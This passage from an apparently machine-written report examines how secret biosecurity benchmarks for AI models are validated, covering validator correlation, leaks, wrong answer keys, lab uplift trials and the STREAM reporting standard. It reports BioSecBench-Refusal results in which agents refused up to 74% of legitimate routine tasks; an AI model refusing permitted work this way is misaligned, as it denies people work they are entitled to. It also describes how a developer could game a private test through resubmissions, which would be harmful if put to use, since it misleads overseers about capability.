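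Validators may also share assumptions about what is dangerous, and so all overlook the same gap. SecureBio, for example, uses BioTIER's refusal set as one guide to what to leave out of its own reports. Marshall and colleagues warn of shared blind spots if every AI developer adopts the same approach to refusals. They already found one in their tests, where most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme.

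We can estimate how much a shared mistake costs. Suppose *n* validators each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average over *m* independent validators would have variance σ²/m, so the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent validators. With five people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two.

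The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption and hasn't been measured in real virologists. The formula also describes averages, while verdicts on an answer key are usually yes or no, but shared mistakes do similar damage to yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each of five validators misses a wrong key 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.2% of the time. If a shared habit decides the verdict for all of them in half of cases, which gives a correlation of 0.5, all five will miss it about 15% of the time.

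### More people, more leaks

Each additional validator is another person who might leak the item. If each validator independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* validators does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Validators who see an item | Worth this many independent ones if r = 0.5 | If r = 0.2 | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2% |
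| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 18% |

When validators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five validators to 20 adds about a quarter of an independent opinion and raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 18%. Choosing validators who are less alike works much better. Two validators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide as much independent opinion as ten with a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of a leak is 2% instead of 10%.

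The 1% figure is also invented, and the real risk varies a good deal from person to person. Someone who works in a supervised room without a phone is presumably a smaller risk than someone who opens the file at home.

### The case for a small, experienced group

When a few reviewers check hundreds of questions, they learn where question writers tend to go wrong and notice contradictions between questions. If one answer depends on a Tris buffer becoming more alkaline as it cools and another depends on the opposite, a reviewer who reads both will notice, but two reviewers who each read one may not.

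A few experienced validators can catch more errors than a larger, less experienced group. Suppose two experienced validators each miss 30% of wrong answer keys, five less experienced ones each miss 60%, and a shared habit leads everyone in a group to the same verdict in half of cases. Both experienced validators will miss a given wrong key about 20% of the time, while all five of the others will miss it about 34% of the time. The smaller group also exposes the question to fewer people.

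So the owner should start with the experienced pair. Adding another experienced colleague from the same circle would reduce the share of wrong answer keys the pair misses from 20% to 16%. Adding an outsider whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would reduce it to 12%, even if that outsider misses 60% of wrong keys when working alone. The outsider is therefore the better addition, even though they are a weaker validator and will probably raise more mistaken objections that someone has to settle.

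Experts may do better still if they discuss an item after answering it blind. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $37,000 for a study of how a group of experts performs on VCT, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The result would help owners decide how to organise their validators.

### Finding different people

Owners can limit the damage from any one leak by dividing the items among validators. With the 33 validators needed to check every VCT item twice, the chance that someone leaks is 28%, compared with 2% if two people read the whole test. The expected number of leaked items is about six in both cases, but a leak by one of the 33 exposes at most 6% of the test, while a leak by one of the two could expose all of it. Dividing the items is therefore better if the owner's main fear is a leak of the whole test. Validators who see only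 their share can't compare items across the test, though one trusted person could still read everything to look for contradictions.

Specialists from nearby fields can take over much of the less sensitive work. Any competent molecular biologist should be able to check many MBCT items, which would leave the virologists more time for VCT and HPCT. A chemist could check a single statement about a buffer without seeing the rest of a virology item. But someone who understands the whole item has to decide which statements are harmless and whether they still make sense on their own.

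Specialists in nearby fields can check a question's arithmetic, wording and routine facts, but they will struggle with the point that makes it hard. This is because SecureBio asks for questions that a trained biologist from a different field couldn't easily answer even after a fairly serious literature review.

Validators recruited abroad bring different laboratory habits. A scientist who works in Nairobi without air conditioning, for example, may be the first to notice that "leave at room temperature" doesn't specify a temperature. Governments could discuss exchanging validators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network works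 on the science of testing and doesn't supply validators, but each member could nominate a few.

Legal restrictions can make it hard to use reviewers from other countries. Security clearances usually go only to a country's own citizens, and American export rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The most sensitive questions may have to stay in one country, but that doesn't justify keeping the ordinary laboratory questions there too.

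Rotating validators also brings in new habits, but those who leave still remember the items they read. If an owner starts with five validators and replaces two each year, 13 people will have seen the items by the fifth year, and the chance of a leak will have risen from 5% to 12%. It is safer to give newcomers mostly new items and show them old ones only when someone has a specific doubt about them.

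Pay affects how carefully validators check. SecureBio pays its contributors per completed task. If an owner pays validators that way, someone who quickly agrees with the answer key earns more per hour than someone who spends an evening finding an error in it. Paying only for errors would encourage quibbling. An hourly fee, plus a bonus for each error that an adjudicator confirms, mostly avoids both problems. The bonus should come from a separate fund, because an owner who pays it and appoints the adjudicator saves money whenever an objection is rejected.

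At least one validator should doubt that AI models make biological attacks much more likely, which is a respectable position. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to mid-2025 models did not improve novices' overall laboratory work by a statistically significant amount, although so few people in either group completed the work that a real effect would have been hard to detect. Mueller and Donoughe themselves say it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

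A sceptic and a believer should agree on the pH of a buffer. They are more likely to disagree about *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The sceptic has a reason to ask whether an attacker would ever need the answer, or whether the wording gives it away. Correcting a wrong answer key will often raise the scores of strong models. Other people have more reason to believe a sceptic who insists on such a correction, because the sceptic is arguing against their own position.

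## Which mistakes survive the checks, and how do they change a model's result?

Experts who answer the questions without seeing the answer key will catch most slips, such as an author typing C instead of B. They won't catch a mistake that every expert makes, or a question that has a correct answer but is unrelated to the risk. For each kind of mistake, the table lists a check that works and one that doesn't.

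| Mistake | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it | Effect on a strong model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miskeyed answer | Blind answers | Grader agreement | Lowers it |
| Ambiguous wording | Validators' written reasons | Literature search | Usually lowers it |
| Several defensible answers | Validators from different laboratories | Validators from the author's laboratory | Usually lowers it |
| Outdated fact | Search of recent papers | Validators who trained with the author | Usually lowers it |
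| Faulty rubric | Second rubric, written independently | Grader agreement | Either |
| Leaked item | Reworded twins, reserve set | Any check of the key | Raises it |
| Belief the whole field shares | Experiment | Blind answers, literature, other models | Lowers it if the model knows better |
| Correct but irrelevant item | Comparison with laboratory work | Any check of the key | Either |

Facts can go out of date after an author learns them. Until May 2019, a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, but scientists now define it through a fixed value of the Planck constant. An author and a validator who both left university before the change might agree that the cylinder is still the standard, though they could find the current definition with a quick search.

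Other questions have several defensible answers. If a laboratory balance drifts, for example, one chemist first checks whether it is level, and another first closes the draught shield. A validator from the question author's own laboratory will probably share the author's habit and approve the answer key.

An irrelevant question can pass every check of its answer. Any expert can confirm that Arnold Beckman invented his pH meter in 1934, but knowing the date doesn't help anyone measure pH. Ho and Berg raise a less obvious example, ProtocolQA, where the mistakes are planted in published protocols and a real user could follow the correct version instead.

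Repeating a check finds fewer mistakes each time, even when many remain. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in a test's key are wrong, 60 because of slips, 30 because laboratories differ, and 10 because the whole field is mistaken. If a round of blind answering catches 90% of the slips, half of the laboratory differences and none of the field's shared mistakes, it finds 69 wrong answers and leaves 31. A second round at the same rates finds only 13 more. That leaves 18 wrong answers, 10 of them shared mistakes that more rounds would not catch, so the drop from 69 to 13 could mislead the owner into thinking the key is nearly free of errors.

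### How wrong keys hide a capable model

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model knows enough to score 80% on a test. The model answers 85% of the sound items correctly. However, 10% of the test's keys are wrong, and the model matches only 5% of those. Its observed score is

0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 5% = 77%.

The developer would conclude that the model is below the threshold, when it is really five points above.

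Let *e* be the proportion of answer keys that are wrong, and *c* and *w* the rates at which the model matches correct and wrong keys. The observed score is (1 − e)c + ew, so wrong keys lower it by e(c − w). This loss grows with *c*, so wrong keys matter most for high-scoring models. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong and *w* is 5%. A model that correctly answers 20% of the items with correct keys loses only 1.5 points, because it would have failed most of the other items even if their keys had been correct. A model that answers 95% correctly loses nine points, and wrong keys account for about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes. Even a model that knew every answer would score 90.5%, so no model could reach a 91% threshold without matching more of the wrong keys.

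A longer test doesn't solve this, because if the new items have wrong keys at the same rate, the error bars shrink around 77% and the developer becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. Correcting keys helps, even if the owner doesn't find every mistake. In this example, the model falls below the threshold only if more than 6.25% of the keys are wrong. A round of checks that reduced the wrong keys from 10% to 3.1%, as in the earlier example, would raise its score to 82.5%.

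The calculation changes if the threshold comes from experts who took the same test, as OpenAI's thresholds do, because wrong keys lower the experts' scores too. If experts answer 80% of the sound items correctly and match 5% of the wrong keys, they score 72.5%, still below the model's 77%. But experts are much more likely to match a wrong key when they share the mistaken belief behind it. If they matched 60% of the wrong keys, they would score 78%, and the more knowledgeable model would appear slightly behind. A mistaken belief that experts share with the question's author therefore distorts this comparison more than a typo does.

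### Mistakes that raise the score

Leaks and lenient rubrics raise scores instead. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test without help from either, which is below the same 80% threshold. If 40% of the items have leaked with their keys and the model matches the key on all of them, its score rises to 82%. The score also rises to 82% if nothing has leaked but the grader passes 40% of the answers that should fail.

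Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a lenient grader marked the model that scored 77% and passed a third of its failing answers, the score would rise to about 85%, which happens to be correct. An owner who then tightened the grading without correcting the keys would make the result less accurate. A developer tempted to blame a high score on leaks has little reason to look for wrong keys, so the owner should schedule checks for both leaks and wrong keys before anyone knows which side of the threshold the model is on.

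### When only an experiment can settle the answer

A chemist with a pH meter can settle the dispute about cold Tris buffer in a few minutes. Many laboratory questions are harder to settle because the same procedure may work one day and fail the next. If one way of preparing a sample succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. An expert who has tried each method five times may sincerely believe that the worse one is better.

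Robots can do some of this work. *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* (The Decoder) describes a six-month project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a harmless fluorescent protein, and an automated laboratory tested them. People prepared and loaded the materials. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they also chose the scientific goal and set the limits of the experiment. The same equipment could presumably test hundreds of disputed statements about ordinary reagents, but not statements about how a technique feels to perform.

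An experiment's result may also hold only in the laboratory that produced it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that water, equipment, reagents and local expertise differ between laboratories, so scientists have to adapt written protocols to each new place. If two laboratories get different results, the question's owner should add the missing condition to the question instead of treating one result as correct.

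For the most sensitive items, the experiment that would show whether the answer key is correct might be the same work that the secrecy is meant to discourage. It could endanger the people who did it, and it would produce new information that others could misuse. Nobody should run such an experiment to repair a test question. The owner can drop the item instead and lose very little, because removing one of VCT's 322 items changes a model's score by at most about a third of a percentage point.

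That argument also applies to most harmless items, since weeks of laboratory work cost far more than one question is worth. An experiment makes sense mainly when many items depend on the same doubtful fact and a harmless material can stand in for anything dangerous. Even then, the result depends on an expert's opinion about whether the stand-in behaves like the original in the relevant way.

Existing laboratory records are a cheaper source of evidence. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent sees the records up to the point where the laboratory made a decision, then proposes the next step. The grader uses 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria to compare the proposal with the laboratory's decision. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria.

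A laboratory's records don't prove that every other choice was worse than the one it made. An agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment would fail many of the criteria. Biologists reviewed every task, which should remove some of these cases. But Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, and this may favour tasks where the recorded answer is disputable, as with the filter in Humanity's Last Exam.

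### A trial in a real laboratory

An owner who has corrected every answer key may still not know whether the test measures a danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study of whether AI models help beginners with practical biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with those models' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the scientists who assessed their results didn't know who had used a model.

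The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the researchers used a virus naturally unable to replicate on its own, which made it safer to study.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that models of about the same generation raised novices' accuracy on written tests more than threefold.

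Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through almost every intermediate step. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

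In a companion survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a quite different result, predicting that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. The researchers had also assumed that growing cells would be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. If validators had rated the difficulty of these tasks beforehand, they might well have agreed with each other and still rated some tasks too hard and others too easy.

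The trial also had a faulty pass mark, the kind of error that could easily appear in a rubric. The researchers first required five micrograms of purified DNA for an intermediate step, but reduced this to one before anyone submitted a sample, to match the capacity of the purification kit. A reviewer who checked only the biology could have missed the problem, which anyone about to use the kit had a good chance of noticing.

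Few organisations could repeat this exercise for every new model. It took 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with paid participants, safety officers, and ethics and biosafety approval. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies regularly, perhaps every six months, instead of at each release. Even on that schedule, the published results would describe older models.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

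Low success in the laboratory could mean that beginners lacked manual skill or that the models gave them bad advice. Written tests can measure only the quality of the advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an answer in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on choosing the right materials from a list, a step that people could complete at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as successful at this step. Many of them had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, which the coding rule allowed.

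The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded. Under the original count, 56 people had a sound plan, and the 21% success rate suggested that most of them failed at the bench. Under the stricter count, up to 41% of people with a sound plan succeeded. The lenient rule had made the models' advice look better than it was and the participants' lab skills look worse. VCT's all-or-nothing scoring would have been stricter.

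Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work anyway. Some of the team work for SecureBio, which has a stake in the argument because it wrote VCT, but the team also included RAND researchers. Their conclusion still fits other evidence from the trial. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The models also seem to have helped most with growing cells, the task that supposedly depended on hands-on skill.

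Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. This suggests a weakness in the written tests, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and a novice may not know which details to mention. Test owners could have someone rewrite a sample of questions the way a novice would ask them, then compare the scores.

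### What written tests can rule out

Sceptics argue that even perfect advice would not remove most of the difficulty. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, written instructions leave out skills that scientists can't put into words and may not know they have. Some knowledge is spread across a team, and no one member has all of it. She adds that beginners can't recognise wrong advice and even experts have to confirm a model's suggestions in the laboratory.

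Facilities are another obstacle. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe access to information as one early stage in a long chain that also requires equipment, materials and training. They want tests that cover the whole chain under realistic conditions. Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory, so their trial didn't test this obstacle.

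Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds of success very low. In her example, a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success. If a model raised three of those steps to 90%, the chance of completing the project would still be low, but it would rise nearly sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.6%. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each of the original steps, the chance would be 39%. However, Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and most people still failed.

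Ho and Berg take the objections seriously but think they can be overstated. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Some laboratory evidence also counts against the objections. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, a result the UK AI Security Institute tested in a real laboratory. Writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out, so this finding and the trial's may both be right.

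Test builders can make written tests more realistic by using raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on such data, because figures selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. But reading a blurred image correctly doesn't show that an agent can handle the physical sample.

A written test can be useful without predicting success in the laboratory, which is the best reply to the sceptics. If a model can't answer questions about troubleshooting an experiment, it probably can't talk a beginner through one. Failing the test is therefore decent evidence of low risk, but passing doesn't settle how risky the model is. This would still be true if a trial found that models made no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on knowledge being enough.

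Written tests best support the conclusion that a failing model lacks the relevant knowledge, but this assumes that the failure is real. Wrong answer keys do the most damage to this conclusion, because a model whose score they lower to 77% looks less capable than it is. Irrelevant questions can also give false reassurance if the model fails them but can answer what a beginner would actually ask. If a model passes, correcting the keys won't show how much it helps someone doing lab work. Only laboratory evidence can show that, and the trial by Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old.

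## What can be reported about the checks without revealing the questions?

When a model fails a secret test, readers can't tell how much incorrect answer keys lowered its score. The test's owner could ask experts to check a random sample of the keys and then publish how many they found wrong, without revealing any biology. Developers publish very few figures of this kind, and the main reporting standard for these tests doesn't require them.

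### The STREAM standard

The STREAM standard, published in August 2025, sets out how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks in their system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has eight authors, including two at SecureBio, and was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For each of its 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for also giving further details.

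| Subject | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Example item | One question and answer, with redactions if necessary | Whether it is typical of the test |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it | Whether anyone checked it, how, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications, instructions, whether agreement was high | Number, recruitment, how they settled disagreements, an agreement statistic |
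| AI grader | Which model, its instructions, whether anyone validated it | Modifications, an example prompt, an agreement statistic |
| Human baseline | Number and qualifications of participants, their score, time and resources | Recruitment, uncertainty, incentives, time actually spent |

A redacted example can be published from almost any test. The Tris question could become "A chemist sets a [redacted] buffer to pH 8.0 at 25 °C. What is its pH at 4 °C?" Readers would see that the question requires a number and a correction for temperature. But without the buffer's name, a chemist couldn't tell that the recorded answer of 7.4 is wrong. A redacted example shows what a test covers and roughly how hard it is, but it usually can't show whether the answer key is right.

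The criterion on answer keys doesn't fill that gap. A developer gets full credit for briefly describing its quality control, even if it doesn't say how many mistakes the reviewers found or how many probably remain. One of the standard's sample passages mentions five excluded questions, but developers don't have to report exclusions. A developer that never validated its AI grader can also get full credit by explaining why. None of the 28 criteria covers contamination.

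STREAM rates reporting, not the tests themselves, so a developer could get a perfect score for its report on a badly flawed test. The report is meant to give outsiders enough information to spot the flaws. They can spot a small expert baseline or a vague grading procedure this way, but not a wrong answer in a secret key.

### What a third party can see

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The standard suggests this for details such as methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and allows it for anything else the developer reasonably thinks it shouldn't publish. A developer could therefore give an institute the full questions, the answer key, the validators' names and the record of every dispute.

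The institute's statement is more useful if it describes how the check was done. For example, the institute could write, "Four chemists with no ties to the owner or the developer each answered 15 randomly chosen questions before seeing the key, and an adjudicator confirmed six wrong answers." This is just as safe to publish as "We have reviewed the test," which could mean that someone skimmed the questions in an afternoon, and it gives readers far more information. SecureBio couldn't provide such a statement for VCT, because it wrote the test.

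### What reports disclosed in 2025

Three of STREAM's authors applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the results show what the developers disclosed voluntarily, not whether they complied. In most cases, two analysts rated each test separately, then all three analysts settled the disagreements and asked the companies to comment.

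In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, eight of 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's description of its ProtocolQA test at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied, but Google's descriptions of its best-documented tests met only five of 19. Anthropic described one private set as 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

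The answer format can change what a score means. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an early version of VCT in which only one option was correct, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them with the multi-select format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

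Nobody seems to have published a similar review of the 2026 reports. The three analysts had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What OpenAI's 2026 cards disclose

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, includes the following about its four laboratory-skill tests:

| Test | Who checked the questions | Expert baseline | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Not stated | Median of 22.1%, number of experts not stated | "Fully held-out" |
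| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Not stated | 19 scientists with PhDs | Uses published protocols |
| Tacit-knowledge set | Not stated | Consensus of 80%, number of experts not stated | Created in-house, unpublished |
| TroubleshootingBench | "Independent expert review" | 12 scientists with PhDs | Procedures not available online |

The card doesn't estimate the number of wrong answer keys in any of these tests, and its descriptions of the two written tests omit who or what graded the answers. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that checks had removed about half the TroubleshootingBench protocols, and the card's entry for that test would be more informative if it included this. The omission shows why STREAM gives no credit for facts in other documents, since readers of the card learn that a review took place but not that it was strict.

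OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra mentions VCT's peer review but not what the reviewers found. The unofficial digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists partners who helped develop one virology test, but does not describe any checks of its questions.

Outsiders can sometimes find a problem with a test from a good description and a score, without seeing the questions. In the protein-binding test described earlier, the models weren't told that exactly one of the five candidates was a true binder. If OpenAI's "pass@4" has its usual meaning, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 0.4% of the problems, and GPT-5.5 Pro never did. Picking one candidate at random each time would succeed on 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had minimal ability to recognise binders, but scores so far below chance suggest that the models usually chose several candidates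 or none. The test may therefore have depended as much on guessing the number of binders as on understanding proteins.

OpenAI has also explained faults in other private tests without publishing their contents. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor at avoiding hateful content, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. In a September 22 entry in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI reported that it had corrected the model's scores on a health test after finding a misconfiguration. An entry such as "corrected four answers in the tacit-knowledge set and recalculated all scores" would be just as harmless.

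### BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of which biology requests AI agents refuse, and is a good example of what outsiders can and can't judge when nearly all the questions are secret. Fourteen specialists wrote the test's 107 tasks, and the team reviewed them internally for accuracy and suitability. In 61 "Routine" tasks, the agent receives a legitimate request adapted from published research. The other 46 are "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Only one task of each kind is public.

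Across 16 combinations of models and agent software, agents refused 7% to 74% of the Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, and 1% to 62% of the Red-Team tasks, which conceal hazards. Most combinations refused a larger share of the Routine tasks than of the Red-Team tasks.

Outsiders can check a fair amount without seeing the questions. Wintermute and colleagues published the scoring rules and the number of tasks by biosafety level, research topic and type of data. They ran every combination they tested three times on each task, for a total of 5,136 runs, and disclosed that about 10% of the runs produced nothing they could score.

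The scoring rules also penalize some reasonable answers. In one version of the test, the agent judges whether a request is acceptable, and on a Routine task it gets credit only if it accepts the request and flags no risk. But Wintermute and colleagues say that Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a sensible agent might refuse some of them. An agent that accepted such a task but noted a minor risk would be marked wrong.

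Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden hazards are fair. An agent may miss one because it lacks the skill to find it, or because the clue is too faint for any specialist to notice. The team could settle this by having specialists who hadn't written the tasks look for the hazards, then publishing how many they found. The team also doesn't report how many tasks the internal review rejected or how often reviewers agreed. In the ordinary version of the test, an AI judge decided whether an agent had refused, and the team hasn't published a comparison with human judgments.

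The two public examples are useful illustrations, but they are weak evidence that the other 105 tasks are sound. If a fifth of the tasks were faulty, two chosen at random would both be sound 64% of the time. The team doesn't say that it chose these two at random, and most people would pick good ones.

### Figures that reveal no question

The owner of a secret test could publish much more about its checks. The examples in this table come from an imaginary chemistry test with 300 questions.

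| Fact | Example | What readers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 12 analytical chemists, 8 physical chemists, 4 biochemists | Whether their expertise fits the test |
| Conflicts of interest | 3 had written questions for the owner, and 1 had worked for a developer | Their independence |
| Blind checks | One validator answered each of the 300 questions, and a second answered 180 of them | How thorough the check was |
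| Disputes | 54, of which 32 ended with the key upheld, 14 with a new key and 8 with new wording | Whether objections changed anything |
| Remaining errors | 6 wrong keys in a later random audit of 60 | How far to trust the scores |
| Grading | Of 200 answers, both graders passed 70, both failed 116, and they split on 14 (8 one way, 6 the other) | Consistency, by any statistic |
| Reserve set | Model scored 10 points higher on exposed questions (95% interval from −3 to 23) | Possible leaks |

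The outcomes of the disputes are more informative than their number. If the test's owner had upheld its own answer key in all 54 disputes, readers would want to know who had decided them. Readers should also know the date of the check and the version of the test it covered, because a correction made in May doesn't affect a score from March.

Some of these facts could identify the validators. In a small specialty, "one analytical chemist from Kenya" may describe only one person, and a validator known to have read dangerous questions could become a target. Reporting only broad fields and totals avoids this, and an outside institute can check the names.

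### How to report an audit of 60 questions

The natural estimate from six wrong keys in a random sample of 60 is that 10% of the test's keys were wrong. The sample is small, so the owner should also give a 95% interval. A good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%.

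| Wrong keys found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 6 of 60 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6% |

Even 60 clean questions are compatible with an error rate of 6%, or 18 wrong keys in a test of 300.

Once the owner corrects the six mistakes, the remaining errors are in the 240 unaudited questions. At the rate found in the audit, there would be about 24, though the number could be between 11 and 48. The owner should therefore report an error rate of about 8% for the corrected test.

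The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not correct for bias if the auditors looked only at questions that AI models had flagged. It also assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong answer key they see. If they notice only 70% of them, finding six suggests that the sample contained eight or nine, or about 14%.

Readers can use the interval to reconsider a model's result. The last section described a model that scored 77% when the threshold was 80%. If *s* is the observed score, *e* the proportion of wrong keys and *w* the rate at which the model matches them, its score on questions with correct keys is

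(s − ew) / (1 − e).

With *w* at 5%, this comes to 85% if a tenth of the keys are wrong, 81% if a twentieth are, and 95% if a fifth are. The model is above the threshold across the whole interval, although its published score is below it. A reader could not know this without the audit figure.

### Could the figures help the wrong people?

One objection to publishing such figures is that they might help someone misuse a model or cheat on the test. It is hard to see how a terrorist would benefit from knowing that a test's owner had corrected 14 answers. Detailed breakdowns are riskier. A table of scores by technique could show which topics the owner considers dangerous and where a model gives the best advice. An owner can publish error rates for the whole test and send the breakdown to an institute. (Wintermute and colleagues published refusal rates for each combination of model and software,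 which seem more useful to someone with bad intentions than a count of rejected tasks would have been.)

Cheating is a more realistic worry if a developer has the questions but not the answer key. The developer could change its model's answer to one question, resubmit, and see whether the score moved. Reporting corrections one at a time creates a similar problem, because each change in a score shows whether the model matched the corrected answer. The owner can limit both problems by restricting resubmissions, making corrections in batches and rounding the scores. The owner can still publish the error rate, since knowing that 10% of the answers in the key are wrong doesn't help anyone work out which ones.

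The opposite objection is that secrecy protects bad tests, and this seems much the stronger objection for totals like those in the table. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as a warning. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem in biology tests than fraud, but readers can't tell a careful test owner from a careless one if neither publishes anything. Epoch AI published its figure for FrontierMath and still kept the problems private.

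Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle to reporting than security. An owner that reports a 10% error rate looks worse than a rival that never checked, so few will want to go first. A requirement that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. STREAM describes its current version as a starting point and says that revisions are expected. A revision could add the number of keys audited and the number found wrong to the criterion on answer keys.
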